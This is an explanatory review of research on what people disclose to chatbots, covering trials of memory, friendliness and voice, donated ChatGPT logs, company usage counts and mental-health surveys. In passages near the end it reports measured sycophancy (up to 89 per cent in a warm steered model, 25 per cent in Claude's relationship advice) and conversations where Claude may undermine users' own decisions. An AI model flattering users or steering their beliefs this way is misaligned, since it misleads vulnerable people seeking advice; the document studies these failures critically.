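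The stranger was also less forgetful than it seemed. Cox and colleagues logged everything people typed to either chatbot so they could fix faults and count words, though they did not read it. One participant said it had been easier to be honest because their thoughts "were not collected and saved", when in fact they had been. An app that lets users switch memory off could give the same false impression.

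This small experiment also fills part of a gap in the DeepMind trial, because it randomized the order of topics. Whatever the topics, people felt closer to their chatbot in the second session than in the first (2.89 against 2.60) and more comfortable disclosing to it (5.92 against 5.66). Closeness rose even with a chatbot that claimed never to have met them, so returning alone seems to have some effect.

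### Three weeks with a chatbot that confides

*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) tested whether a chatbot that reveals things about itself, as friends usually do, can keep people talking openly beyond a single session. In a study Lee first published with colleagues in 2020, 47 students used a chatbot on Facebook Messenger every evening for three weeks. It first asked all of them about their mood and their day. It then made small talk with two of the three groups, revealing a little about itself to one and a lot to the other. Every other day it also asked everyone sensitive questions, such as whether they had suffered abuse or how they would prefer to die. During these questions it revealed nothing about itself and gave only brief replies like "I understand".

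Students whose chatbot had revealed the most about itself in small talk gave deeper answers to the sensitive questions throughout the three weeks. They also enjoyed the conversations more and felt more intimacy. But when the students described their day, the three groups shared information and thoughts in nearly the same depth.

Each group had only 15 or 16 students, so a few candid people could have influenced the averages. Students whose chatbot disclosed nothing about itself also had no small talk, so they spent less time with the chatbot each evening. Comparing the groups whose chatbots disclosed a little and a lot avoids this second problem, because both groups chatted about the same topics.

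These students knew they were not anonymous. They had met the researchers in person and knew that the research team would receive every conversation. In a later phase, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional who would see what they shared, and students in each group continued to disclose to the chatbot as deeply as before. People who have had weeks to get used to a chatbot may not need the protection of talking to a stranger. But these students were paid volunteers without serious mental health problems, and they could skip any question, so they may not have found the professional's involvement very threatening.

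### Friendlier and colder versions of one model

Kirk and colleagues could vary friendliness much more finely. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, on pairs of friendly and distant replies, and added it to the model's numbers or subtracted it from them. Adding it made the model joke, express emotions, talk about itself and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They used five strengths, from −1 to +1, and assigned each participant one strength for the whole month.

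The friendlier versions made people more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, but only by 2.5 points out of 100 compared with the colder ones. Comfort averaged 68 across all versions, so most of it did not depend on friendliness. Friendliness had a larger effect on how well people felt understood (10 points) and how sad they were when a week's conversations ended (6 points). On most measures the moderately friendly version (+0.5) did best, and the friendliest one put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was at about +0.3.

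The topic of conversation mattered more. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to emotional and personal topics and half to debates about UK policy. Those with emotional topics were more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, by 4 points in the first week and 9 in the fourth. This is the clearest sign in any of these trials of an effect that builds over weeks, and it came from the topic rather than from memory or charm. But the policy group had little occasion to share personal thoughts, so some of them may have been guessing how comfortable they would be.

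Enjoyment and attachment also changed differently over the month. In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. When the study ended, 44 per cent chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In a separate study in which people had talked to the chatbot only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

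### Typing and talking for a month

Neither Kirk's trial nor Lee's used speech. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that compared speech with typing. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a professional-sounding voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose.

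People spent the most time with the expressive voice (6.2 minutes a day) and the least with text (4.4 minutes). Yet they disclosed more when they typed, based on a language model's grades of each conversation for personal information, thoughts and feelings. They disclosed more information and thoughts to the expressive voice than to the professional one, but no more feelings.

Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private because nobody nearby can overhear it, but they did not record where people were, so they could not test this. The typed chatbot also gave empathetic replies more often, in 47 per cent of its messages, compared with 43 per cent for the expressive voice and 29 per cent for the professional voice. It revealed about as much of itself as the user did, which could have encouraged users to say more, as in Lee's study, or the chatbot could have been copying them. The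 disclosure analysis was exploratory and can't separate these explanations.

### Relying on the chatbot

The DeepMind trial is the only one of the five to report whether people accepted wrong answers. After the last conversation, participants had to list up to 20 uses for a paper clip. They would earn ten cents for each physically possible use, and another two dollars if every use on their list was possible. They could open a box of suggestions from an AI assistant and copy as many as they liked. Half of these were meant to be impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal.

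People who had used the chatbot with memory copied 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group (d = 0.05), and people with a profile copied 0.17 more (d = 0.07). Chance could easily explain both differences. The memory group did copy about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group (d = 0.17, p = 0.027), but this result was exploratory. It also would not show overreliance, only reliance, because those suggestions were good.

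The task is very different from relationship advice. Someone who knows that a paper clip can't slice bread might still accept a chatbot's mistaken explanation of why her husband has gone quiet. Some of the "impossible" uses are also debatable, such as replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paper clip can do.

A daily question came closer to real advice by asking participants whether they would act on what the chatbot had told them that day. Their willingness rose a little with each session in every group. On the first day, however, people in the memory and profile groups were less willing than the control group (d = 0.35 and 0.41). The memory chatbot had nothing to remember yet and differed only in its instructions to personalise its replies, so even this careful trial did not isolate the effect of memory.

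The researchers also report that people became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had a profile. Their figures don't measure the size of this fall, because they compare human advisers with the chatbot at the end of the study. After adjusting for initial comfort, the control group was more comfortable consulting the chatbot than a friend (d = 0.62), an expert such as a therapist (0.66) or an acquaintance (1.26). The profile group was more comfortable with experts than the control group was (d = 0.29). The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so makes a poorer substitute for a person. Five days of thinking about people who drain or hurt them might also have put participants off human advisers. A group that thought about the same topics without a chatbot would have helped to rule this out.

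In Kirk's trial, reliance meant that people had wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, or had used its information or acted on its advice that week. The friendlier versions raised reliance by 2.7 points out of 100, and emotional topics raised it by 8.6. The gap between emotional and political topics grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. A debate about policy gives people little advice to act on, which would explain much of the gap but doesn't obviously explain why it grew.

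Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence instead, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. At average levels of use, people who typed ended the month slightly more dependent than people who talked, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Typing also drew out more disclosure, but the trial does not show that one led to the other. People who discussed personal topics were slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics, so talking about oneself does not always increase dependence. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were more dependent in every mode, but this may be because those who already felt they needed it chose to use it longer.

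None of these trials tested whether people would follow bad personal advice, but Kirk and colleagues separately tested their model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Over a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used, its sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent in the coldest version to 89 per cent in the friendliest. Users may therefore rely a little more on a friendlier version when its answers deserve less trust.

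## Conversation logs: what people tell deployed chatbots

Everyone in the trials knew researchers were studying them, and most talked about topics someone else had chosen. In conversation logs, people talk to a chatbot about topics they choose themselves. But without random assignment, logs are much better evidence of what people disclose than of why.

### Three hundred donated histories

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed log study so far, analysed the chat histories of 300 people. It relied on the GDPR, the EU law that entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers used Prolific, a recruitment website for paid research participants, to find people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. They explained how to request the data and paid $5 for each donated set of conversations.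 Half of the donors lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain or France. Their histories ran from December 2022 to January 2026 and contained about 825,000 turns, each made up of a user's message and ChatGPT's reply. The analysis covers about 756,000 of these turns, mainly because it leaves out the earliest and latest months, when too few donors were active.

The donors had written their messages before anyone asked for them, so they weren't trying to impress a researcher. WildChat, an earlier public collection, came from a chatbot service whose users knew in advance that others would see their conversations. A sample of its most active users averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 for the donors. WildChat users may have kept their conversations short partly out of caution, but they may also have used the service mainly for quick, single tasks.

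Donated logs have their own biases. Someone who had told ChatGPT about a crime could ignore the invitation to donate, so the worst secrets are probably missing. The donors were also heavy users, mostly men, and mostly under 35.

There was too much text to read by hand, so Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label it. The model flagged each user message that contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, which includes names, contact details and income as well as more sensitive matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation. It also classified each turn by whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant that follows instructions, an advisor that offers expertise, or a companion on a more equal footing.

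To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers coded 50 conversations (262 turns) by hand. The labels were correct 79 per cent of the time for personal data and 72 per cent of the time for the user's relationship with ChatGPT. If the errors were random, they would mostly make differences between groups look smaller. But they could exaggerate a difference if GPT-4o tended to label ChatGPT a companion whenever the user sounded upset.

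Donors revealed personal data in 35 per cent of their conversations and 22 per cent of their turns. The most common kinds were locations (12.9 per cent), family and friends (12.8), health (11.7), business or projects (11.5), and personal views and feelings (10.7). Karnam and colleagues describe these figures as shares of turns, but they add up to almost 60 per cent, far more than the 22 per cent of turns that contained personal data. They may be shares of only those turns, unless people usually revealed several kinds at once.

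These counts are a poor measure of how intimate the disclosures are. A donor who mentions living in Turin and one who describes an abortion both count as having revealed personal data. People also reveal a lot because the task requires it. A cover letter, for example, needs a work history, however formal or casual the chatbot is. More than half of the conversations about job searches and e-mail drafting contained personal data, as did 51 per cent of those about health and more than half of those about mental health.

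### Companions, advisors and assistants

People who donated their ChatGPT logs revealed personal data in more than 35 per cent of the turns in which they treated it as a companion, compared with 18 to 20 per cent when they treated it as an advisor or assistant. This looks like strong evidence that people disclose more to a chatbot when they treat it as a friend rather than a tool.

Companion turns, though, made up only 14.2 per cent of the total. Of every 100 turns, about 5 were companion turns with personal data, and about 16 were advisor or assistant turns with such data. So people using ChatGPT for advice or practical help produced roughly three-quarters of the turns that revealed something personal. Privacy rules that applied only to companion use would not cover most of those turns.

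The gap also can't show that an intimate interface makes people disclose more, because all the donors used the same product. "Companion" here describes how someone wrote to ChatGPT. GPT-4o applied the label to social or empathetic exchanges, so the label and the outcome partly measure the same thing. If a woman types that she hasn't spoken to anyone since her divorce, that sentence is both a disclosure and a reason to label the turn as companion use.

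The topics also differed between companions and assistants. Role-play made up 43.3 per cent of companion conversations and mental health another 24.3 per cent. People mostly used assistants for practical tasks, such as drafting e-mails (11.3 per cent), translation and other language tasks (11 per cent) and making art (9 per cent). People reveal more when they discuss their mental health than when they ask for a picture, whatever kind of chatbot they use.

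The table uses invented figures to show how topics alone could produce a gap of this size. In both columns, people reveal personal data in half of their turns about mental health and 15 per cent of their other turns, so treating the chatbot as a companion has no effect.

| Invented figures | Companion turns | Advisor and assistant turns |
|---|---|---|
| Turns about mental health | 600 | 100 |
| Mental health turns with personal data | 300 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
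| Turns about anything else | 400 | 900 |
| Other turns with personal data | 60 (15%) | 135 (15%) |
| All turns with personal data | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 185 of 1,000 (18.5%) |

Companion turns still come out almost twice as revealing, because more of them are about mental health.

The invented mix is more lopsided than the real one. If mental health made up 24.3 per cent of companion turns, as it did of real companion conversations, the same invented rates would give about 24 per cent instead of 36. Some other topics should narrow the gap, because health (20.8 per cent) and finance (15.7 per cent) were common topics with advisors, and assistants handled job applications. Mental health therefore probably explains only part of the difference.

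Role-play could explain some of the rest. GPT-4o searched only the user's messages for personal data, so it may have labelled a character's invented home town or unhappy marriage as the user's own.

Karnam and colleagues report the rates by role and by topic separately. A fairer test would compare companion and advisor turns within conversations about mental health. That comparison could still mislead, because people in the most distress may be the most likely to write to ChatGPT as a friend and may also have the most to disclose.

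### Replies that sound human

Donors revealed personal data in 26 per cent of the turns in which ChatGPT behaved like a human, compared with 20 per cent of the turns in which it didn't. Human-like behaviour included using "I", claiming feelings ("I am glad") and expressing sympathy. But each turn is a user's message followed by ChatGPT's reply, so the disclosure comes before the human-like behaviour. ChatGPT writes "I am so sorry you are going through this" because someone has just described something painful. Researchers would have to look at what people write next to find out whether such replies encourage disclosure.

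Changes over time offer slightly better evidence. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language rose from about 30 to about 60 per cent. The rate at which donors wrote to it as if to a person, with "you", "please" or "lol", stayed between 20 and 30 per cent. The share of donors who revealed some personal data in a given month rose from 60–70 per cent to over 90 per cent. OpenAI changed the model for everyone, so the donors did not cause the change in its language by choosing a friendlier chatbot.

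Much else changed at the same time. GPT-4o brought better voice and image features. Conversations on it were also more often about health (up 33 per cent) and mental health (up 19 per cent) than those on the older GPT-3.5 models, and less often about programming (down 52 per cent). Similar changes appear in data from beyond the 300 donors. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 per cent of requests. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work has fallen from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent of requests on consumer accounts. These shifts could themselves increase disclosure, because people who want advice about their own lives usually have to describe them.

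Heavier use would also raise the monthly figure, because a single disclosure is enough for a donor to count. If every message had a 22 per cent chance of containing personal data, someone who sent five messages in a month would have a 71 per cent chance of revealing something at least once, and someone who sent ten would have a 92 per cent chance. Real disclosures come in clusters, so the true figures would differ. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people tend to use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. The rise in the number of people disclosing may therefore have little to do with ChatGPT's manner.

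### Speaking to ChatGPT

Donors treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2 per cent of audio turns and 13.7 per cent of other turns. Karnam and colleagues suggest that speaking makes it easier to treat ChatGPT as a social partner. The difference may also arise because people who want company are more likely to choose audio than people who want help with a task such as writing a spreadsheet formula.

Yet in the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned speech or text at random, people disclosed more when they typed. The two results could both hold if people who use speech for companionship mostly make small talk. In the same trial, people who talked to the expressive voice had more casual conversation and asked fewer factual questions than people who typed or talked to the professional voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues,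 2025) reports that among participants who could choose their own topics, small talk was the main category whose share grew as use increased. A man who chats to ChatGPT about football while he cooks is using it as a companion, but he may reveal nothing private.

### Following ChatGPT's suggestions

ChatGPT often ends a reply with a question or an offer to do something more. Karnam and colleagues counted users as following ChatGPT's lead if, at least once in a conversation, they accepted such an offer or supplied the information it asked for. Users did this in 42.3 per cent of companion conversations, 34.4 per cent of assistant conversations and 25.3 per cent of advisor conversations. In another 55.6 per cent of advisor conversations, ChatGPT made suggestions and the user took up none of them.

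These figures measure how often people follow a chatbot's lead in conversation, so they don't show that people rely more on a companion's answers than on an advisor's. If ChatGPT asks the man with the vodka how long he has been drinking and he replies "since March", he has followed its lead without acting on any advice. Someone who gets a clear answer about a tax deadline and ignores the offer of a reminder may still file the return as ChatGPT said. Only experiments that plant wrong answers can test overreliance directly.

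About 60 per cent of the conversations in which people followed ChatGPT's lead contained personal data, compared with about 40 per cent of those in which they rejected its suggestions. Part of this gap results from how following is defined, because it includes answering a personal question. The gap still shows that a conversation can become more revealing because people answer a chatbot's questions, as they did in the trial by Zhan and colleagues.

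ChatGPT has also been asking more questions. Users followed at least one of its suggestions in about 11 per cent of conversations before GPT-4o and in almost 50 per cent afterwards. Ending replies with a question may affect disclosure more than a friendly tone does, and designers could change how replies end without making the chatbot less friendly.

### What the companies have counted

The companies that run chatbots can study far more than 300 people. OpenAI estimated how common several kinds of sensitive conversation are in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, counted emotional conversations in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and requests for advice in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues,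 2026) sorted health conversations with the Copilot chatbot by purpose.

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a given week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Users active in a given week | 0.15% |
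| OpenAI | Signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Messages | 0.03% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Conversations with an emotional or psychological purpose | About 4.5 million conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | About 639,000 conversations from different users | About 6% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Questions about symptoms or about managing a condition | Over 500,000 health conversations | About 19% |

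The rows are not comparable with one another because the figures are shares of different things, namely users, messages and health conversations.

### Suicidal thoughts and attachment

OpenAI's small percentages represent many people. The newsletter Platformer calculated that with 800 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent meant 1.2 million people a week whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI's example of such attachment is someone who seems exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being.

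OpenAI warns that small changes in how it detects such rare conversations could considerably change the figures. A detector that catches most of the real cases will also raise false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 in every 100,000 users wrote about planning suicide in a given week. A detector that found 90 of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users would report about 190 people, or 0.19 per cent, more than half of them by mistake.

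A weekly share is also a poor guide to how many people raise the subject in a year. The yearly number may not be much higher than 1.2 million if the same people return to it every week, but it could be many times higher if most of them mention it once.

These figures also can't show whether ChatGPT draws out thoughts that people would otherwise keep to themselves, because they don't include how many users had suicidal thoughts and said nothing. They do show that a general-purpose assistant receives disclosures every day where a poor response could have very serious consequences.

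How well a chatbot handles conversations about suicide and self-harm is also hard to measure. Using automated graders, OpenAI found that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose these cases because models tend to fail on them, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

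### Emotional conversations and personal guidance

Anthropic's figure of 2.9 per cent covers conversations in which people sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play for emotional or psychological reasons. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations. Karnam and colleagues found companion use in 14.2 per cent of ChatGPT turns, but much of the difference may come from how the two studies counted. Anthropic removed story-writing and very short role-play, whereas in Karnam and colleagues' study GPT-4o could label a single friendly turn as companion use in a conversation about something else. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, and some people who wanted it will have gone elsewhere.

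Anthropic found that in longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, although the user hadn't come for that. In conversations with 50 or more user messages, people worked through psychological trauma and conflicts at work. This fits the idea that disclosure deepens step by step, but describing a trauma also takes more messages.

The 2026 figure of 6 per cent covers conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, including many unemotional ones about jobs and money, so it doesn't mean that emotional use has doubled. Health and wellness accounted for 27 per cent of these requests, careers for 26, relationships for 12 and personal finance for 11. Anthropic also counted only one conversation per user this time, so a person who talked to Claude every night counted the same as one who asked a single question.

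Some questions were high-stakes, such as those about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Some users told Claude that they had come to an AI because they couldn't get or afford professional help.

Telling Claude more did not guarantee a better answer. Anthropic's automated grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Users also disputed Claude's view most often in relationship conversations (21 per cent, against an average of 15 per cent in other areas), and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. Some did so by supplying a lot of one-sided detail. A woman might spend an hour describing her husband's faults, for example, but Claude would still have only her account.

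Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training, because other things also changed between the models.

A separate Anthropic study looked for conversations in which Claude might undermine people's ability to form their own beliefs and make their own decisions. Mild forms appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations, according to The Decoder, and the risk was highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. People have to reveal a good deal to get useful answers on these subjects. But a chatbot also has much more room to influence someone who asks about a marriage than someone who asks about a spreadsheet, so the overlap doesn't show that disclosing makes people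 more suggestible.

### Companion apps

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed chat histories donated by users of a companion chatbot and divided the conversations into those with low and high self-disclosure. In the low group, people mentioned daily routines, general hopes about dating or abstract thoughts on personal growth. In the high group, they told personal, emotionally intense stories. Emotional distress came up in 60.8 per cent of the high-disclosure conversations, suicidal thoughts in 18.0 per cent and substance use in 17.5 per cent.

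The 18.0 per cent and OpenAI's 0.15 per cent are shares of different things, so they don't show that companion apps attract more than a hundred times as much talk of suicide. The 18.0 per cent is a share of only the most revealing conversations, from people who chose a companion chatbot and then chose to donate their chats. OpenAI's figure is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, including people who used it for routine tasks such as converting units. The donated chats do show that when people confide deeply in a companion chatbot, the subject is often one on which a bad reply could do serious harm.

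The same study linked companion use to lower well-being, more strongly among people who disclosed more. This finding comes from a single comparison of more than 1,100 people, so it can't show whether confiding made them feel worse or they confided more because they already felt bad. Disclosure by itself did not predict lower well-being. After accounting for companion use, the researchers found a slight, barely significant link between disclosure and higher well-being in one of their three models, and no link in the other two.

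### Phones, desks and the time of day

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025, excluding business accounts, and separated them by device. On phones, where the paper calls Copilot a "confidant", health was the most common topic at every hour of the day. On desktop computers, where the paper calls it a "colleague", work and careers led during office hours and technology led at other times.

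The word "confidant" overstates what the data show. The most common combination on phones was health with searching for information. People searched for health information long before chatbots existed, and looking up the symptoms of measles, for example, doesn't involve confiding in anyone. The report also only ranks the topics, so health could lead by a lot or a little.

In the later study of health conversations, from January 2026, general information made up about 40 per cent of conversations. The study's software put unclear cases in that category, so a question about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, counted as general even if the user had just started taking it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore treat their figure for personal questions, about 19 per cent, as a minimum. The software sorted short summaries that a language model wrote after other software had removed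 names and numbers. The results could show that someone had asked about a symptom, but not how much they had revealed.

*Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports that questions about symptoms and conditions made up twice as large a share of health conversations on phones as on desktops. The share about emotional well-being was 75 per cent higher on phones, while the share about research and academic work was three times as large on desktops. Because these figures are shares, a medical student's essay questions on a desktop lower the share of every other topic there. Phones could therefore look more personal even if the same number of people asked about their own symptoms on both devices.

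The direction agrees with Melumad and Meyer's experiments, but these logs have the same weakness as their field studies: people use phones and computers at different times. The share of health conversations about emotional well-being rose from 3.4 per cent in the morning and daytime to 4.3 per cent in the evening and 5.2 per cent at night, when phones also overtook desktops. At night, people may feel worse, have more time to think, be unable to reach a doctor, or be in bed with a phone and nobody watching. To separate these explanations, Microsoft would have to compare the two devices at the same hour, preferably for the same people.

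About one in seven of the questions about symptoms and conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. Tolmachev and colleagues see this as a sign that people use Copilot to help them care for others. People who feel comfortable with a chatbot can also disclose someone else's medical history to it. When the man with the vodka told the chatbot about his drinking, he also told it about his wife and children, who had no say in what he disclosed.

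## Surveys and case reports on taking mental health problems to chatbots

Conversation logs only record what people typed to a chatbot, but researchers can use surveys to ask what people told their friends and doctors and why they chose a chatbot. But survey results differ so much that the percentages mean little unless you know what each one measured.

In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, 16 per cent of American adults had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 49, and 35 per cent said they used AI for mental health support in a typical week. The weekly figure is higher than the yearly one, but the two surveys covered different age ranges.

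Age explains part of the difference, since only 8 per cent of people over 50 in the KFF poll had done it. But even among those under 30, the figure was 28 per cent over the year. The questions also differed. Ueda asked on how many days a week people used AI "to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns", and defined these concerns broadly enough to include personal difficulties, so complaining to ChatGPT about a flatmate could count. Ueda also recruited from a commercial panel of people who answer online surveys for money, who probably use AI more than most. KFF drew its sample at random and interviewed some people by phone. Ueda warns against treating the 35 per cent as a national estimate.

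Surveys of younger people also vary. In early 2025, McBain asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought "advice or help when feeling sad, angry, or nervous" (*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, 2025). In November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed the same age group again (*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 2026). Neuroscience News describes results from the Healthy Minds Study, an annual survey of US college students. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* surveyed only adults who already used generative AI.

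| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain, early 2025 | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever sought advice or help from AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults | Information or advice in the past year | 16% |
| Healthy Minds Study, 2024–25 | 675 students at two institutions | Use of AI for mental health | 18% |
| McBain and colleagues, late 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever used a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% |
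| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | 584 adult users of generative AI | Emotional support or coping advice | 29.3% |
| Ueda | 1,805 Americans aged 18–49 | At least one day in a typical week | 35% |

If about half of all adults use generative AI, then 29.3 per cent of users is about 15 per cent of adults, almost the same as KFF's result.

Between the two surveys of 12- to 21-year-olds, nine months apart, the share who used chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1 to 19.2 per cent, but the share who did so at least monthly may hardly have changed. In the first survey, 65.5 per cent of users sought such advice at least monthly, according to Scimex's *Young people are using AI for mental health advice*, compared with 42.8 per cent in the second. That is 8.6 per cent of all young people in the first survey and 8.2 per cent in the second, so most of the growth may have come from people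 who had tried it once or twice. The first survey had only 112 users, though, so its figure for monthly use is rough.

Even a precise survey may not show much about how much people disclose. In the KFF poll, 11 per cent of adults had looked up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, and 9 per cent had talked through personal concerns "like a conversation with a companion". Only the second group had clearly disclosed anything personal. Figures for teenagers are often even less specific. WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings* cites a survey in which two-thirds of teenagers used chatbots and 28 per cent did so every day, but those figures include homework use, so they don't show how many teenagers treat a chatbot as a companion.

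### Who brings these problems

People in distress are the most likely to turn to AI for mental health support. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, 29.3 per cent of all users did so, compared with 47.0 per cent of those in severe distress, and distress predicted this use better than anything else the study measured. In the Healthy Minds Study, students with severe anxiety, moderate or severe depression, or suicidal thoughts were about twice as likely as others to use AI for mental health.

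Ueda similarly found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support. Odds are the ratio of people who do something to people who don't, so if 30 per cent of people without symptoms used AI, about 42 per cent of otherwise similar people with symptoms would. Suicidal thoughts did not predict whether someone used AI at all, but they did predict heavy use, such as an hour a day on three or four days a week, with odds 2.4 times as high. Only 99 people in the sample were heavy users, but a bad answer could do the most harm to this group.

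Use of AI for mental health advice also varies with access to care. KFF found that 30 per cent of uninsured adults had used it this way, compared with 14 per cent of insured adults. The figure was also higher among Black adults (21 per cent) and Hispanic adults (19 per cent) than among white adults (12 per cent). These groups overlap, since younger and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured.

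Two results count against the idea that people confide in chatbots because they have nobody else. Ueda asked people how many friends they could confide in, and the 15 per cent who had none were no more likely than the rest to use AI for support. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, people who scored high on attachment avoidance, a tendency to keep other people at a distance and not depend on them, were less likely to use AI for support than others who were equally distressed. Perhaps people who dislike confiding in others dislike confiding in general, even in a friendly chatbot.

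### The reasons people give

Many more people like a free service than have no alternative to it, so survey answers about cost depend heavily on how the question is worded. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center report, that 22 per cent of American adults had used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost. That is about two-thirds of the 34 per cent who had used them for any of eight health reasons. KFF asked a narrower question, and only 19 per cent of people who used AI for health said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 27 per cent of recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14 per cent could not.

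Speed was the most common reason for asking chatbots about health in both the Pew and KFF polls. In KFF's, 65 per cent of users said wanting quick information or support was a major reason. Embarrassment and privacy were less common reasons but still mattered to many people. In KFF's poll, 36 per cent of users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. In Pew's, 18 per cent of adults, or about half of the users, had asked a chatbot for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Both polls asked about health in general, so the answers cover physical as well as mental health problems.

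Speed and cost have little to do with how intimate an interface feels, since a hospital's formal chatbot could also be free and answer at three in the morning. The answers about embarrassment and privacy do concern how the setting feels, but they compare a chatbot with a person, so they don't show whether people would tell a friendly chatbot more than a formal one. None of these surveys varied the chatbot's tone, name or memory, so they can't isolate the effect of the interface.

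*Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) reports that students and other adults rated AI better than therapists for access and cost, and therapists better for emotional support and personal attention. Yet the advantages in access and cost did not predict who adopted AI, whereas beliefs that AI offered emotional benefits and suited them personally did. If nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot is cheap, that belief can't explain why some people use one and others don't. The feel of the conversation may therefore matter more than people's stated reasons suggest, although people may also try a chatbot for some other reason and discover the emotional benefits afterwards.

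Privacy is an ambiguous reason because it can mean privacy from other people or from companies. In KFF's poll, 77 per cent of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information they give to AI tools. But 41 per cent of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, and 65 per cent of this group were also concerned about its privacy. They may have been sure that their family and colleagues would not find out, and accepted some risk from the company to get an explanation. Pew's users were also divided about sharing personal health information with a chatbot, with 29 per cent very or extremely comfortable, 42 per cent somewhat comfortable, and 26 per cent not too or not at all comfortable.

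### Secrets kept from other people

DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of AI users have told a chatbot something they kept from people they trust. Among self-described AI enthusiasts who use chatbots, the share was 56 per cent. According to CyberInsider, DuckDuckGo conducted the survey itself, with 1,944 US adults from an online panel. The company sells privacy products and runs its own AI chat service, so it benefits if people worry about telling secrets to other companies' chatbots.

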